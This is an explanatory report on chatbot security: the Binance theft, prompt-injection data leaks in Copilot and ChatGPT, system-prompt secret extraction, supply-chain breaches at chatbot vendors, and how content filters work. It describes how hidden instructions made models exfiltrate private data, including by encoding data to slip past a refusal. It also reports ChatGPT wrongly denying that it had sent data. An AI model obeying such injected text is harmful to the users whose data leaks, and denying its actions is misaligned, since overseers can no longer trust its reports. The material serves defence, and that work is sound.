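Published summaries of Binance's findings don't identify the AI tool, its permissions or what the attackers asked it to do. The attackers may have injected instructions into it, or they may equally have used it as an employee would, with Engineer B's login, in which case its access was too broad. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* says the hackers exploited a flaw in the tool, but the passages it quotes from Binance mention only "compromised internal AI tooling".

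Some reports also make it easy to confuse the internal tool that the attackers used in October with software from earlier in the attack. According to Khaleej Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview to compromise computer before $6.3-billion attack* (2026), the trouble began in June when an employee downloaded a tampered AI tool. In the more detailed accounts, Engineer A was looking for an AI coding tool, and the tampered program was Homebrew.

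Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues that this internal tool was the only new element in the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal lists the other steps: a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. In Segal's view, people have spent years asking what hackers can do with AI but have thought much less about the risk from AI that the victims themselves have installed.

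The list of older techniques matches Binance's account. Segal's argument is a little more credible because Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so it would gain more from alarm about fake interviews than about AI tools. But Segal goes too far in calling this the first large incident to raise the question publicly. In the Instagram takeovers five months earlier, outsiders had already used a company's AI tool against its users. The Binance case is new in a narrower way, because the tool was internal and the attackers had to break into an employee's computer to reach it.

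The findings also don't show that the theft depended on the AI tool. The attackers already controlled one company computer and knew whom to target next, so they might have reached the other two engineers by another route. The final step used different software. Binance's preliminary findings point to unauthorised access to its wallet-signing service, which approves transactions. The attackers used it to give their own program partial control over a hot wallet, which stays connected to the internet for everyday payments. The signing service had the authority to approve this and the attackers did not, so it too acted as a confused deputy, apparently without any AI.

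Binance says it has since rebuilt the AI tool and the controls on who can use it. This suggests access to the tool was part of the problem, but the company also rebuilt or replaced the other systems the attackers had touched.

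## How can private information leave through a chatbot?

A chatbot that can't pay refunds or reset passwords can still give away private information. In 2025 and 2026, researchers showed that an outsider could steal emails and files through Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT by getting the model to read hidden instructions. The two companies fixed the flaws, and researchers then found others in the same products. Chatbots also leak information without hidden instructions when a developer writes a secret into the system prompt or lets the chatbot search documents that the user isn't allowed to open.

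### The three conditions for theft

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that together let an attacker steal data by indirect injection: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker could have written, and a way to send data out. Companies usually add each one for a good reason, often at different times.

Tarnfield's support chatbot has all three. When Ruth asks about her tent, the order lookup puts her name and home address into the context, and retrieval adds a stranger's review. The review could contain an instruction to end the reply with a picture from an outside website and to put the customer's address in the picture's URL. If the chatbot followed it, Ruth's browser would request the picture as soon as it displayed the reply. The request would carry her home address to the attacker's server, which logs every request, and Ruth would notice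 at most a broken image.

Tarnfield could stop this leak at any of three points. If the order lookup returned only the items and delivery status, the context would contain no home address to steal, though Ruth might still type private details into the chat. If the crawler skipped reviews, the instruction would never reach the model, but the shop would also have to deal with delivery notes, since customers write those and the order lookup returns them. If the chat window loaded no pictures from other websites, the browser would never send the request, even if the model followed the instruction in the review and wrote out the whole address.

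The last change is probably the least disruptive for Tarnfield, because customers rarely need pictures from other sites. But it prevents only this kind of theft, and the review could still give Ruth a false refund policy or a link that she might click.

The help-desk email is harder to protect because a stranger writes the message, the chatbot can look up orders while it drafts an answer, and the answer goes back to the stranger. At present, an employee can catch a draft that contains someone else's address. If Tarnfield started sending the drafts automatically, an attacker could get private information in the reply itself, without using pictures or links.

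### The ways out

Web addresses are the most common route, because whoever writes an address can put data in the part after the site's name. A link leaks the data when someone clicks it, and a picture leaks it without a click. According to Willison's *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version*, Roman Samoilenko demonstrated the picture route against ChatGPT in 2023 with a one-pixel image. Code in a reply can also send data out, as it did with session cookies at Lenovo. A site can use a content security policy to tell the browser to load pictures only from approved sites.

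That rule doesn't affect tools, because they run on a server. An attacker can use any tool that fetches a web page, sends an email or writes somewhere the attacker can read to send out private information. Willison describes a set of tools for the code-sharing site GitHub that met all three conditions on its own, because it could read bug reports from strangers, open private code and publish proposed changes.

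Private information can also leave through network lookups, which are easier to overlook. Before a program contacts a website, it looks up the site's numerical address in the domain name system (DNS), and the request can reach a server that the site's owner runs. The name in the request can contain private information. If a firewall blocks the connection but allows the lookup, that information can still get out.

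If the attacker is the person in the chat, the chatbot's reply is enough to give them private information. Someone who breaks into the chatbot vendor's servers can copy stored conversations without going through the chatbot.

### Leaks that began with an email

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using the emails, files and chats they can open. Outsiders can't use it, but they can email people who do. In January 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, found a flaw it called EchoLeak, which let a single email make Copilot leak an employee's data. The employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. If they later asked a question and Copilot retrieved the email, it followed the email's instructions and put the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image.

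Four safeguards failed, as Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, explains:

- Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed the email, because the team had worded it as a request to the human recipient and never mentioned an AI.
- Copilot removed outside links and pictures from its replies, but recognised only one of the ways to write them.
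- The browser could load pictures only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request.
- Copilot normally names its sources, but it left this one out because the email told it to.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and it told the people who found the flaw that no customers had been affected. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Copilot now strips pictures and the overlooked kind of link from outside content before the model reads it. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

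The only people known to have taken data through EchoLeak were researchers running a test, so Reddy and Gujral overstate it when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused real data theft from a product in use. Willison (2025) saw EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that had already worked in a dozen products. The new part was that the victim only had to use Copilot normally.

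Ravia thinks the underlying fault is that text from outside the organisation could direct the model to data inside it. Copilot was a confused deputy because it used the employee's access to the files on behalf of whoever sent the email.

ShadowLeak, found by Zvika Babo and colleagues at the security company Radware, also began with an email. It affected Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report. If a user had connected Deep Research to Gmail and the web, hidden text in one email could make it find personal details in the inbox and open a web address containing them. Radware's *ShadowLeak* reports that the first attempts failed because the model identified the request as malicious. A later version got the model to encode the details first, supposedly as a security measure, so the software that opened the address received only a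 meaningless string. This version worked every time in repeated tests.

The request came from OpenAI's servers, not the user's browser, so an employer monitoring its own computers and network would not have seen it, and the list of approved picture sites didn't apply.

OpenAI responded by allowing ChatGPT to open web addresses only exactly as it had received them. Less than two months after this fix, Babo reported a workaround, which Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes. An attacker could supply many complete addresses in advance, and ChatGPT could then spell out a name by opening some of them, unaltered, in a particular order.

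ZombieAgent could also continue stealing data in later chats. ChatGPT's memory keeps notes about the user between chats. OpenAI had barred ChatGPT from using this memory after a connected service such as Gmail in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use the memory first and the service second. Instructions in a shared file could therefore make ChatGPT save a note to read the attacker's email before every answer. In another test, the attack collected addresses from the inbox so that the attacker's server could send the same email to each of them.

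Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* reports that OpenAI fixed these flaws in mid-December 2025 and that Radware published them on 8 January. Radware doesn't describe the second fix. Both Radware reports cover only the company's own tests and mention no real victims.

### Leaks that began with a click or a paste

An outsider's text can also reach a chatbot when the user clicks a link. A link to Copilot can contain a question, which Copilot answers when the page opens. Dolev Taler of the security company Varonis used this feature to attack Copilot Personal, Microsoft's version for consumers. The victim only had to click a link to Microsoft's real website, and Copilot then ran the attacker's instructions in the victim's logged-in session.

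Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) reports that Copilot's protection against leaks checked and removed private data from only the first request to an outside website, so an attacker could get the data out by telling Copilot to do everything twice. The attacker's server could then reply with further instructions, each based on what Copilot had just revealed, and this continued even after the victim closed the chat.

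Microsoft patched Reprompt in January 2026, and business customers who used Microsoft 365 Copilot were never exposed. Varonis mentions no victims and doesn't explain the patch. It advises other vendors to treat text in links as untrusted and to apply every safeguard to repeated and follow-up requests too.

The fourth case involved the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code, for example to analyse a spreadsheet. This environment was supposed to have no outside connection, but researchers at Check Point found that data could leave it through DNS lookups. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ChatGPT Security Issue Enabled Data Theft via Single Prompt*, the researchers uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included a patient's name and entered a malicious prompt. Their server then received details from the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT whether it had sent the information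 to anyone, it said it had not.

The user had to enter the malicious prompt, but many people copy prompts from websites that promise to save them time. OpenAI closed the route on 20 February 2026, and nobody has established whether criminals had used it. A company investigating a suspected leak needs network records, because the model may have no information about what the software around it sent.

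### What happens when companies block one route at a time

Varonis found two more Copilot flaws that resembled Reprompt. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026), published in June, describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version that Reprompt hadn't affected. This attack also started with instructions in a link. The Hacker News (2026) explains that the instructions told Copilot to search the mailbox and put an email's title in a picture's address, and that two older kinds of web flaw then helped the data get out. One was in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, and the attacker could use it to make Bing's servers send requests. Bing had been on the list of approved picture sites that Ravia printed a year earlier, so it was the second approved service found to have this weakness, after the Teams service in EchoLeak.

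Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on the consumer version of Copilot. A link could again start the attack without confirmation, this time using an undocumented setting. The researchers found the setting in Copilot's explanation of why such an attack was impossible. Copilot could then read the victim's connected Gmail account and send what it found to an outside server, using its ordinary ability to fetch and summarise web pages.

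| Finding | Product | Reported | Fixed | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | January 2025 | May 2025 | Picture, through an approved Microsoft service |
| ShadowLeak | ChatGPT Deep Research | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | Web address that the model filled in and opened |
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | August 2025 | January 2026 | Second request to the same website |
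| ZombieAgent | ChatGPT | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | Choice among ready-made web addresses |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | Page fetched for a summary |
| Network side channel | ChatGPT | – | 20 February 2026 | DNS lookup |

According to The Next Web, Microsoft patched the Reprompt flaw in January. By then, Microsoft had received the report on CoSnitch, which it took about eight months to fix.

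Willison observes that vendors usually fix such leaks quickly by blocking the channel the data left through. That stops the reported attack, but the product still reads both private data and text from strangers, so an attacker only has to find another way to send data out. OpenAI's rule about web addresses, for example, prevented the model from writing data into an address, but data can also leave through any choice the model makes that an outsider can observe.

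Limiting which sites a chatbot can contact is a stronger protection than limiting what a web address can look like. If ChatGPT could have opened only a short list of trusted sites, neither ShadowLeak nor ZombieAgent would have reached the attacker's server. However, EchoLeak showed that an attacker can get around such a list if even one approved service forwards requests to other sites.

The safest fix is to remove one of the other two conditions for the current task. For example, a chatbot that has read a stranger's email could lose web access for the rest of that chat. This would spoil some products, such as Deep Research, which people connect to their inbox so that it can combine their emails with information from the web.

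Closing routes one at a time still has some value. Radware's researchers needed many attempts to get past OpenAI's safeguards, and a less skilled attacker might have given up. No real victims are known in the four main cases, but that is only weak evidence that there were none, because an employer could hardly have detected a leak from OpenAI's servers. Aim Security, Radware and Varonis all sell protection against such attacks, so they benefit when a flaw sounds alarming, but the chatbot vendors' repairs confirm that the flaws were real.

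A company like Tarnfield can ask its vendor for a list of every outside address that the chat window, the tools and any code-running environment can contact, including through DNS. A vendor that can't produce this list probably doesn't restrict which addresses they can contact.

### Secrets in the system prompt

Developers sometimes put passwords, access keys or confidential rules in a system prompt and tell the model not to reveal them. The secret is then in the context of every conversation, and the model may reveal it despite the instruction. Kaya and colleagues extracted what looked like system prompts from most of the small websites they tested. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini, 2026) cites a larger study from 2025, which found that 92.2% of 14,904 customised versions of ChatGPT were vulnerable.

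Serpa and colleagues tested the models themselves in a project called Nevan. They used all 363 text models available on 6 October 2026 through OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through a single account. Each model received a system prompt containing a random 16-character code and an order never to reveal it in any form. An AI agent running on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash then tried to get the code, with a researcher steering it for most of the project. An attempt counted as a success only if the exact code appeared in a reply.

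The agent got the code from 296 models, or 82%. Excluding 17 that couldn't take part, for instance because they produced only audio, the share was 86%. For 183 of the 296, the agent needed only one message, which asked the model to translate its instructions into French or reword them in simpler English. A model may treat this as a harmless language exercise and copy the code along with everything else.

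Fifty models never revealed the code, including the newest from the largest American companies, such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Once only about 50 models had not revealed it, roughly 2,700 further conversations extracted it just once more. Newer models were not always safer, however. GPT-5 never revealed the code, but its successors GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each did at least once, and so did Claude Opus 4.8.

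The headline figure counts each model once, however many people use it, and the catalogue includes many models built for role-play that a shop would never buy. A model counted as leaking if a single attempt succeeded, so the study doesn't measure how often attempts work. The prompt also didn't say what the code was for, and a model might guard something labelled as a bank password more carefully. But the count leaves out partial and disguised leaks. One of the 50 models, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, gave away part of the code. A model that didn't reveal the code in the study might also still reveal it to someone else.

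The study is therefore a poor guide to how often a particular shop's prompt will leak, but it is strong evidence against relying on a model to keep information secret. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep anything that would do harm if exposed out of the prompt, even if the prompt firmly forbids the model to reveal it. Filters can catch some leaks, but they aren't needed to protect information that the model never receives.

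Most secrets can be moved out of the prompt without any loss. The key to Tarnfield's order system belongs on the server, where the order lookup code can add it to each request after the model supplies the order number. Confidential rules need more thought. If the prompt tells the chatbot to offer a 20% discount to customers who threaten to leave, anyone who reads it could threaten to leave just to get the discount. The shop could instead have its own code decide who qualifies, based on purchase history, and give the model only the result. The prompt would then contain only instructions about tone and topics, which Tarnfield could publish without much harm.

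### When the chatbot can read more than the person asking

A chatbot that retrieves documents can leak them even when nobody is attacking it. Suppose Tarnfield gives its staff a chatbot that answers questions from the company's shared files. To build the search index, the vendor's software logs in with an administrator's account, splits every file into fragments and copies them into one store. Only two managers could see the payroll spreadsheet, but its fragments are in the store without that restriction. When a warehouse worker asks what a team leader earns, the system retrieves the fragments that match best, and the chatbot answers with a colleague's salary.

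The model behaved correctly in using the salaries, because it received them as material for an answer. An instruction in the system prompt not to discuss pay would require the model to keep the whole spreadsheet secret, and such instructions rarely protected the 16-character code.

The reliable fix is to check permissions before the text reaches the model. The software stores a record with each fragment of who may open the original file. When someone asks a question, the server identifies them from their login and searches only the fragments they may read. The check has to use current permissions, because a manager may restrict a file after the software has copied it. The software also has to remove fragments of deleted files from the store. Testers can verify this by logging in as the least privileged employee and asking for information that only a manager should see.

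A chatbot that respects permissions can still reveal private information. Many companies have files that everyone has permission to open but nobody used to find, such as an old list of redundancies in a forgotten folder. A chatbot that searches by meaning will find such a file in seconds. The company has to correct the permissions on these files before it connects the chatbot.

Checking the user's permissions doesn't stop indirect injection. Copilot works with the permissions of the employee using it, so an attacker who takes control of it can reach everything that employee can open, according to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Serpa and colleagues list a 2024 case in which a message in a public channel of the workplace chat program Slack made its AI assistant leak data from the victim's private channels through a link. The Hacker News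 describes a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise that an attacker could exploit through a shared document, a calendar invitation or an email.

Permission checks stop employees from reading one another's files, but they don't stop these attacks, because the employee using the chatbot is allowed to see the data that the attacker steals. Reddy and Gujral therefore recommend controlling access by where text came from as well as by who is asking. Under such a rule, Copilot would not put an email from an unknown sender in the same context as internal files. The employee could still ask for a summary of the email, but would have to ask about the files separately.

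## What risks come from the companies that supply the chatbot?

A company that rents a chatbot usually gives the vendor its customers' conversations and access to some of its other systems. Someone who breaks into the vendor can use both without messaging the chatbot, and can often reach many of the vendor's clients at once. In August 2025, thieves used access tokens from the chat product Drift to copy records from hundreds of companies. Weak passwords, shared servers and tampered software left other chatbot suppliers and their clients exposed in 2025 and 2026.

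### What the vendor holds

Tarnfield's vendor holds its clients' chat transcripts, including any personal details in them, along with the credentials for the clients' order and refund systems and the secret key to its own account with the model provider. Customers write at all hours, so the running software always needs these secrets. Encrypting them in storage therefore does little to stop an intruder who controls the servers that decrypt them.

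Many online services issue such credentials under a standard called OAuth. An employee of the client logs in once and approves the connection, and the service gives the vendor a token, which the vendor's software uses instead of a password. Two-factor authentication normally applies only to the employee's login, so it doesn't stop a thief who has copied the token.

If 500 shops use the same vendor, its servers may hold 500 of these credentials. A good vendor probably protects its servers better than a small shop protects its own, so renting a chatbot can make a break-in less likely. But a single break-in at the vendor could expose the credentials of all 500 shops.

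### The tokens stolen from Drift

Drift puts a chat window on companies' websites. The sales software company Salesloft has owned Drift since 2024. Many Drift clients had connected it to Salesforce, an online service where companies keep customer records and support tickets.

According to notices in Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June 2025, and downloaded code and explored the company's systems. The intruder then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens for clients' connections to other software. CyberScoop pointed out in September that Salesloft hadn't explained how the intruder got into the GitHub account. The security firm Mandiant's final summary of the investigation doesn't either.

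From 8 to 18 August, the thieves used the tokens to export large amounts of data from clients' Salesforce accounts. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the thieves mainly wanted credentials, because they searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Support tickets are a good place to look for these, since people paste settings and error logs into them.

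Cloudflare (2025), which runs network and security services for websites, published a detailed account of its own losses. The thieves first logged in to its Salesforce account on 12 August and spent several days counting records and checking how much they could export. On 17 August they copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. They deleted the export job, but Cloudflare reconstructed the theft from the remaining logs. It found 104 Cloudflare access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, but saw no suspicious activity involving them.

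In The Record's *Salesloft*, Austin Larsen of Google puts the number of victims at 700 or more. Many lost mainly business contact details and support tickets. The Record lists among the victims Wealthsimple, a Canadian investment service, which reported that the intruders accessed customers' government IDs and Social Insurance numbers.

According to Google, Salesloft and Cloudflare, the thieves presented the tokens directly to Salesforce, which accepted their queries because the tokens were genuine. The language model played no part in the intrusion they describe, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. A chatbot with scripted answers would have been just as exposed if it had held the same tokens. The chatbot matters here because it was the reason so many companies had given one supplier standing access to their customer records.

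Salesloft revoked Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August and assured clients without a Salesforce connection that the problem didn't affect them. The assurance was wrong. On 28 August, Google confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email feature and used them to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised clients to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised.

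### The records of McDonald's job applicants

Paradox.ai makes Olivia, a chatbot that collects job applicants' details on McHire, a recruitment platform used by 90% of McDonald's franchisees. In June 2025, security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry spent a few hours examining it, as they describe in *Would you like an IDOR with that?* on ian.sh. They first tried prompt injection, but Olivia seemed limited to prepared answers.

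They then noticed a login link for Paradox staff and entered "123456" as both the user name and the password. This made them administrators of a test restaurant. Tony Smales, a technology consultant quoted by Communications of the ACM, says that Paradox created the account for internal testing in 2019 and never removed it from the live system.

A second flaw exposed real applicants' data. Each chat had a number, and when the researchers requested a lower number than their own, the server returned another applicant's record because it didn't check whether their restaurant was allowed to see it. The record included the applicant's name, email address, phone number and home address, and a token for logging in as that person.

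Carroll and Curry write that they could have retrieved the data of more than 64 million applicants. Their own test application was numbered slightly above 64 million, which suggests how many records they could access. The number of people is probably smaller. Paradox's *Responsible Security Update* (2025) says that most of the chat records weren't tied to a candidate and contained no personal information, and some people must have applied more than once.

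Far fewer records are known to have left the system. The researchers downloaded seven, five of which contained personal details. Paradox says that nobody else had logged in to the test account since 2019. But Carroll and Curry write that anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox could have made the same requests, so someone could have misused a different account earlier.

Paradox stressed that the incident affected only one client, but Krebs on Security (2025) found a wider weakness in data that malware had stolen from a Paradox developer's personal device that same June. The developer had at some point used the same seven-digit password for several clients' Paradox accounts, including those of Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. The malware also stole a login cookie for Paradox's own systems, set to expire in December. Paradox replied that few of the passwords still worked and that it had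 required multi-factor authentication since 2020. Krebs on Security does not report any break-in at those clients.

Paradox shut the test account within two hours of the researchers' report and confirmed the next day that it had fixed both flaws. The researchers had struggled to find anyone to tell because Paradox published no security contact. The company has since promised to provide one and to reward people who report flaws.

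### Google's shared environment for chatbot code

Many companies build customer service chatbots on Dialogflow CX, a Google Cloud service. Its "playbooks" set out how a chatbot should handle a conversation. In April 2025, Google began letting developers add pieces of their own code, called Code Blocks, to a playbook, according to Google Cloud's *Dialogflow release notes*. That November, Varonis reported a serious flaw in how Google ran this code.

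Google Cloud clients group their resources into projects. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains that all the chatbots that used Code Blocks in the same project ran them in one shared environment. Code from any of these chatbots could overwrite a system file that handled the code for all of them. An attacker needed only permission to edit one chatbot's playbooks, which a contractor might have or a thief might get with an employee's login.

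The altered file gave the attacker the full conversation history of every chatbot that used the shared environment. It could also replace a chatbot's replies with the attacker's text, such as a request to log in again that captured the customer's password. The attacker could then restore the original Code Block so that everything looked normal in the client's console while the altered file kept running. Google's logs didn't record the change to the file. The environment also had open access to the internet, even if the client had set network rules to stop its data from leaving.

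The Hacker News' *Rogue Agent Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Hijack Google Dialogflow CX Chatbots* (2026) reports that only someone with editing rights could have carried out the attack. The sharing Varonis described was confined to one project, so one Google customer couldn't have used it to reach another's chatbots. But an agency that kept ten shops' chatbots in the same project would have exposed all ten to anyone who could edit one.

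Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. In Axios' *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, Google said that it knew of no sign that customers had been compromised and that they needed to do nothing. Varonis doesn't know of any attacks before the repair either, but it still recommends checking past playbook updates for unfamiliar users, addresses and times. That seems the better advice, because an attack that leaves so few traces could easily have gone unnoticed.

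Google has fixed two other Dialogflow flaws, each with its own entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. NVD's *CVE-2025-13427 Detail* (2025) describes a login bypass that let outsiders use restricted chatbots. Google corrected it in versions released after 20 August 2025. NVD's *CVE-2026-4764 Detail* (2026) describes a missing permission check that could have let a logged-in user with certain roles take over a whole project by importing a malicious playbook. Google patched it on 15 March 2026.

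### A tampered library for calling language models

Chatbot vendors also depend on suppliers, including unpaid ones. LiteLLM is a free library, or package of ready-made code, that lets a program call many companies' language models in the same way. Developers usually install it from PyPI, the public index of Python packages. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions there.

According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious code searched machines that installed it for cloud credentials, database passwords and environment variables, the settings in which programs commonly keep their model keys. It then sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. The LiteLLM team believes the attack began with Trivy, a security scanner it ran when building new versions. Attackers had compromised Trivy earlier and apparently used credentials stolen that way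 to publish under LiteLLM's name.

LiteLLM says the bad versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. A company checking whether it installed them should use PyPI's longer estimate, since PyPI runs the index and LiteLLM tells users to check a period of over five hours. The number of victims is unknown. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so 119,000 downloads could come from far fewer companies.

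PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetched whatever version was newest. A lock file prevents this by recording the exact version to install and a checksum, which changes if anyone alters the package. LiteLLM's official ready-to-run image used fixed versions, so its users were not affected. PyPI also suggests waiting a few days before installing any new release, except for urgent security fixes. A three-day wait would have avoided both bad versions. Waiting relies on someone else finding the problem first, and in this case PyPI received 13 reports from users. If everyone waited, the researchers who scan new packages would have to find such problems.

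A shop like Tarnfield may never have heard of LiteLLM, but its vendor could have installed a bad version that morning and lost the keys to the shop's order system.

### What a buyer can check

Tarnfield can't inspect its vendor's servers, but it can limit what the vendor's credential allows. The security company Sophos (2025) used Drift without connecting it to Salesforce, which greatly reduced the risk to its customers' data. Tarnfield's chatbot needs a connection to the order system, so the shop should make that connection as narrow as possible. The credential should let the vendor look up one order at a time but not export the whole table, and Tarnfield's server can cap the total refunded each day.

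The server can also accept the credential only from the vendor's network addresses. Drift's genuine traffic came from a known list of addresses, and the thieves logged in to Cloudflare's account from others, so enforcing that list would have blocked those logins. This restriction wouldn't stop an intruder who sends requests through the vendor's own servers. Replacing tokens regularly also helps, but thieves can finish before the next replacement. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its Salesforce connections every week, and the thieves needed only five days from their first login to the final export.

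Nobody can steal transcripts that the vendor has already deleted. Clari/Salesloft deletes them on request, but the client has to remember to ask, so automatic deletion after a fixed period is safer. Tarnfield has to keep chats long enough to settle refund disputes, but it hardly needs them for years. Clients also need to shut down old connections to the vendor. Secureworks, which belongs to Sophos, had shut down its Drift account and all the connections to it in April 2025, four months before the thefts.

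Isolation between clients is harder to judge from outside. Tarnfield can ask whether clients share a database, a set of keys or a place where custom code runs. With the vendor's permission, it can also open two trial accounts and try to read one account's chats from the other. A similar test with two restaurants' accounts could have caught the missing check at McHire.

Security certificates are weaker evidence. Krebs on Security notes that in February 2019 Paradox announced it had passed audits for two demanding standards, ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II. Its later penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, also missed the "123456" account. Paradox explained that in 2019 it hadn't held its contractors to its internal security standards. A buyer should therefore ask whether an audit covered contractors, test accounts and the chatbot product itself. The answer can go out of date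 as the vendor takes on new suppliers. Between February and May 2026, Clari/Salesloft announced three new suppliers for services including Drift.

Tarnfield should log every order lookup and refund on its own server, and set an alert for unusual numbers of either. It would then have a record that an intruder at the vendor couldn't erase, and wouldn't have to wait for the vendor to notice a theft. Cloudflare learned of the Drift thefts on 23 August, eleven days after the thieves first logged in and three days after Salesloft revoked the tokens.

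The contract can require the vendor to report a suspected break-in within a day or two, before the vendor knows its full extent. The vendor's early assurances may be wrong, as they were for Drift's email connections, so as soon as Tarnfield hears of a break-in, it should replace every credential the vendor holds. Tarnfield also needs a way to serve customers without the chatbot, because the vendor may take it offline, as Salesloft did with Drift from 5 to 16 September.

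## How do AI content filters decide, and what do their errors cost?

Most content filters give each piece of text a score and block it if the score reaches a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more honest customers. Attacks are rare in ordinary traffic, so even a filter that seldom makes mistakes can raise about twenty false alarms for every attack it catches. These errors affect some customers more than others, depending on their topic, language or dialect. Attackers can also trigger these errors on purpose.

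### Four ways to check a text

The simplest filters are lists of words and patterns. They match exact characters almost instantly, and an administrator can see which entry blocked a message. But a rule against the word "kill" would also block a customer asking how to kill mould on a tent, and an attacker can choose other words. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested a set of such rules, which caught only 3.5% of attacks.

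Small classifiers learn from examples labelled as attacks or harmless messages. Some count words, while others convert the message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that uses embeddings of 384 numbers. One version multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and a constant to get *z*, and converts *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). The versions the paper recommends took 53 to 70 milliseconds on average on a graphics processor.

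A second language model can act as a judge, which checks text against a set of written rules and returns a verdict. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) found that the two best judges they tried outperformed their company's own small classifier on unfamiliar messages. But the classifier took about 50 milliseconds on an ordinary processor, roughly 400 times faster than the judges on the same hardware, which implies that a judge takes about 20 seconds. Judges run much faster on graphics processors. Ahmed and colleagues cite 255 milliseconds for Llama Guard 2, a model that Meta trained for this job. Some judges also write out their reasoning before the verdict, and every extra word adds delay and cost. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) describe a judge that makes the best case that a message is harmless, then the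 best case that it is harmful, and compares them.

The fourth kind of filter, a probe, uses the protected model's internal signals. As the model processes each token, it calculates thousands of intermediate numbers. The probe multiplies these by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score. Because the model has already calculated the numbers, a probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates about 377,000 operations per token for a probe on a mid-sized open model, compared with 8 billion for a small separate judge. Only the company that runs the model can install a probe. Tarnfield's vendor rents its model, so it would have to rely on the provider.

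Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic combined a probe with a judge to protect Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe checks every conversation and passes about 5.5% of them to the judge. The system uses 3.5% as much computing power as the previous filter. In a month-long trial on real traffic, it would have refused 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the first published version. The new design explains only part of that drop, because the team's later copy of the old design refused 0.073%. The filter checks only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

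### Where to put the filter

An input filter runs before the model, so blocking a message also saves the cost of a reply. Reviews bypass Tarnfield's input filter, but the vendor could check them when its crawler stores them. Nobody is waiting for an answer at that point, so even a slow judge would be practical.

A filter on tool calls screens the request for $180 before Tarnfield pays it. This is the last chance to stop the payment, but the filter can't replace the login check that confirms who placed the order.

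An output filter can miss a harmful reply in code words because it doesn't process the question. Cunningham and colleagues therefore built a filter that reads the question and reply together and checks the reply while the model is still writing it. Per attempt, testers found serious gaps in this filter less than half as often as in the older arrangement of separate input and output filters. It needed 50% more computing power, so the team then looked for designs that needed less.

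Each added check makes a false alarm more likely. Suppose Tarnfield ran ten checks, covering Ruth's message, the four fragments of retrieved text, both tool requests, both results and the final reply. If each check wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%.

### Why most alarms can be false

Three measures describe a filter's performance:

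- Detection rate = number of attacks flagged ÷ number of attacks
- False positive rate = number of harmless messages flagged ÷ number of harmless messages
- Precision = number of attacks flagged ÷ number of all messages flagged

The detection rate and false positive rate describe how a filter treats attacks and harmless messages, respectively. Precision also depends on how common attacks are. If *D* is the detection rate, *F* the false positive rate and *p* the share of messages that are attacks, then precision = *Dp* / (*Dp* + *F*(1 − *p*)).

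Suppose a large shop receives 100,000 messages a day, of which 50 are attacks, and can choose between two filters. The strict one catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. The lenient one catches 70% and wrongly flags 0.1%.

| Average per day | Strict filter | Lenient filter |
|---|---|---|
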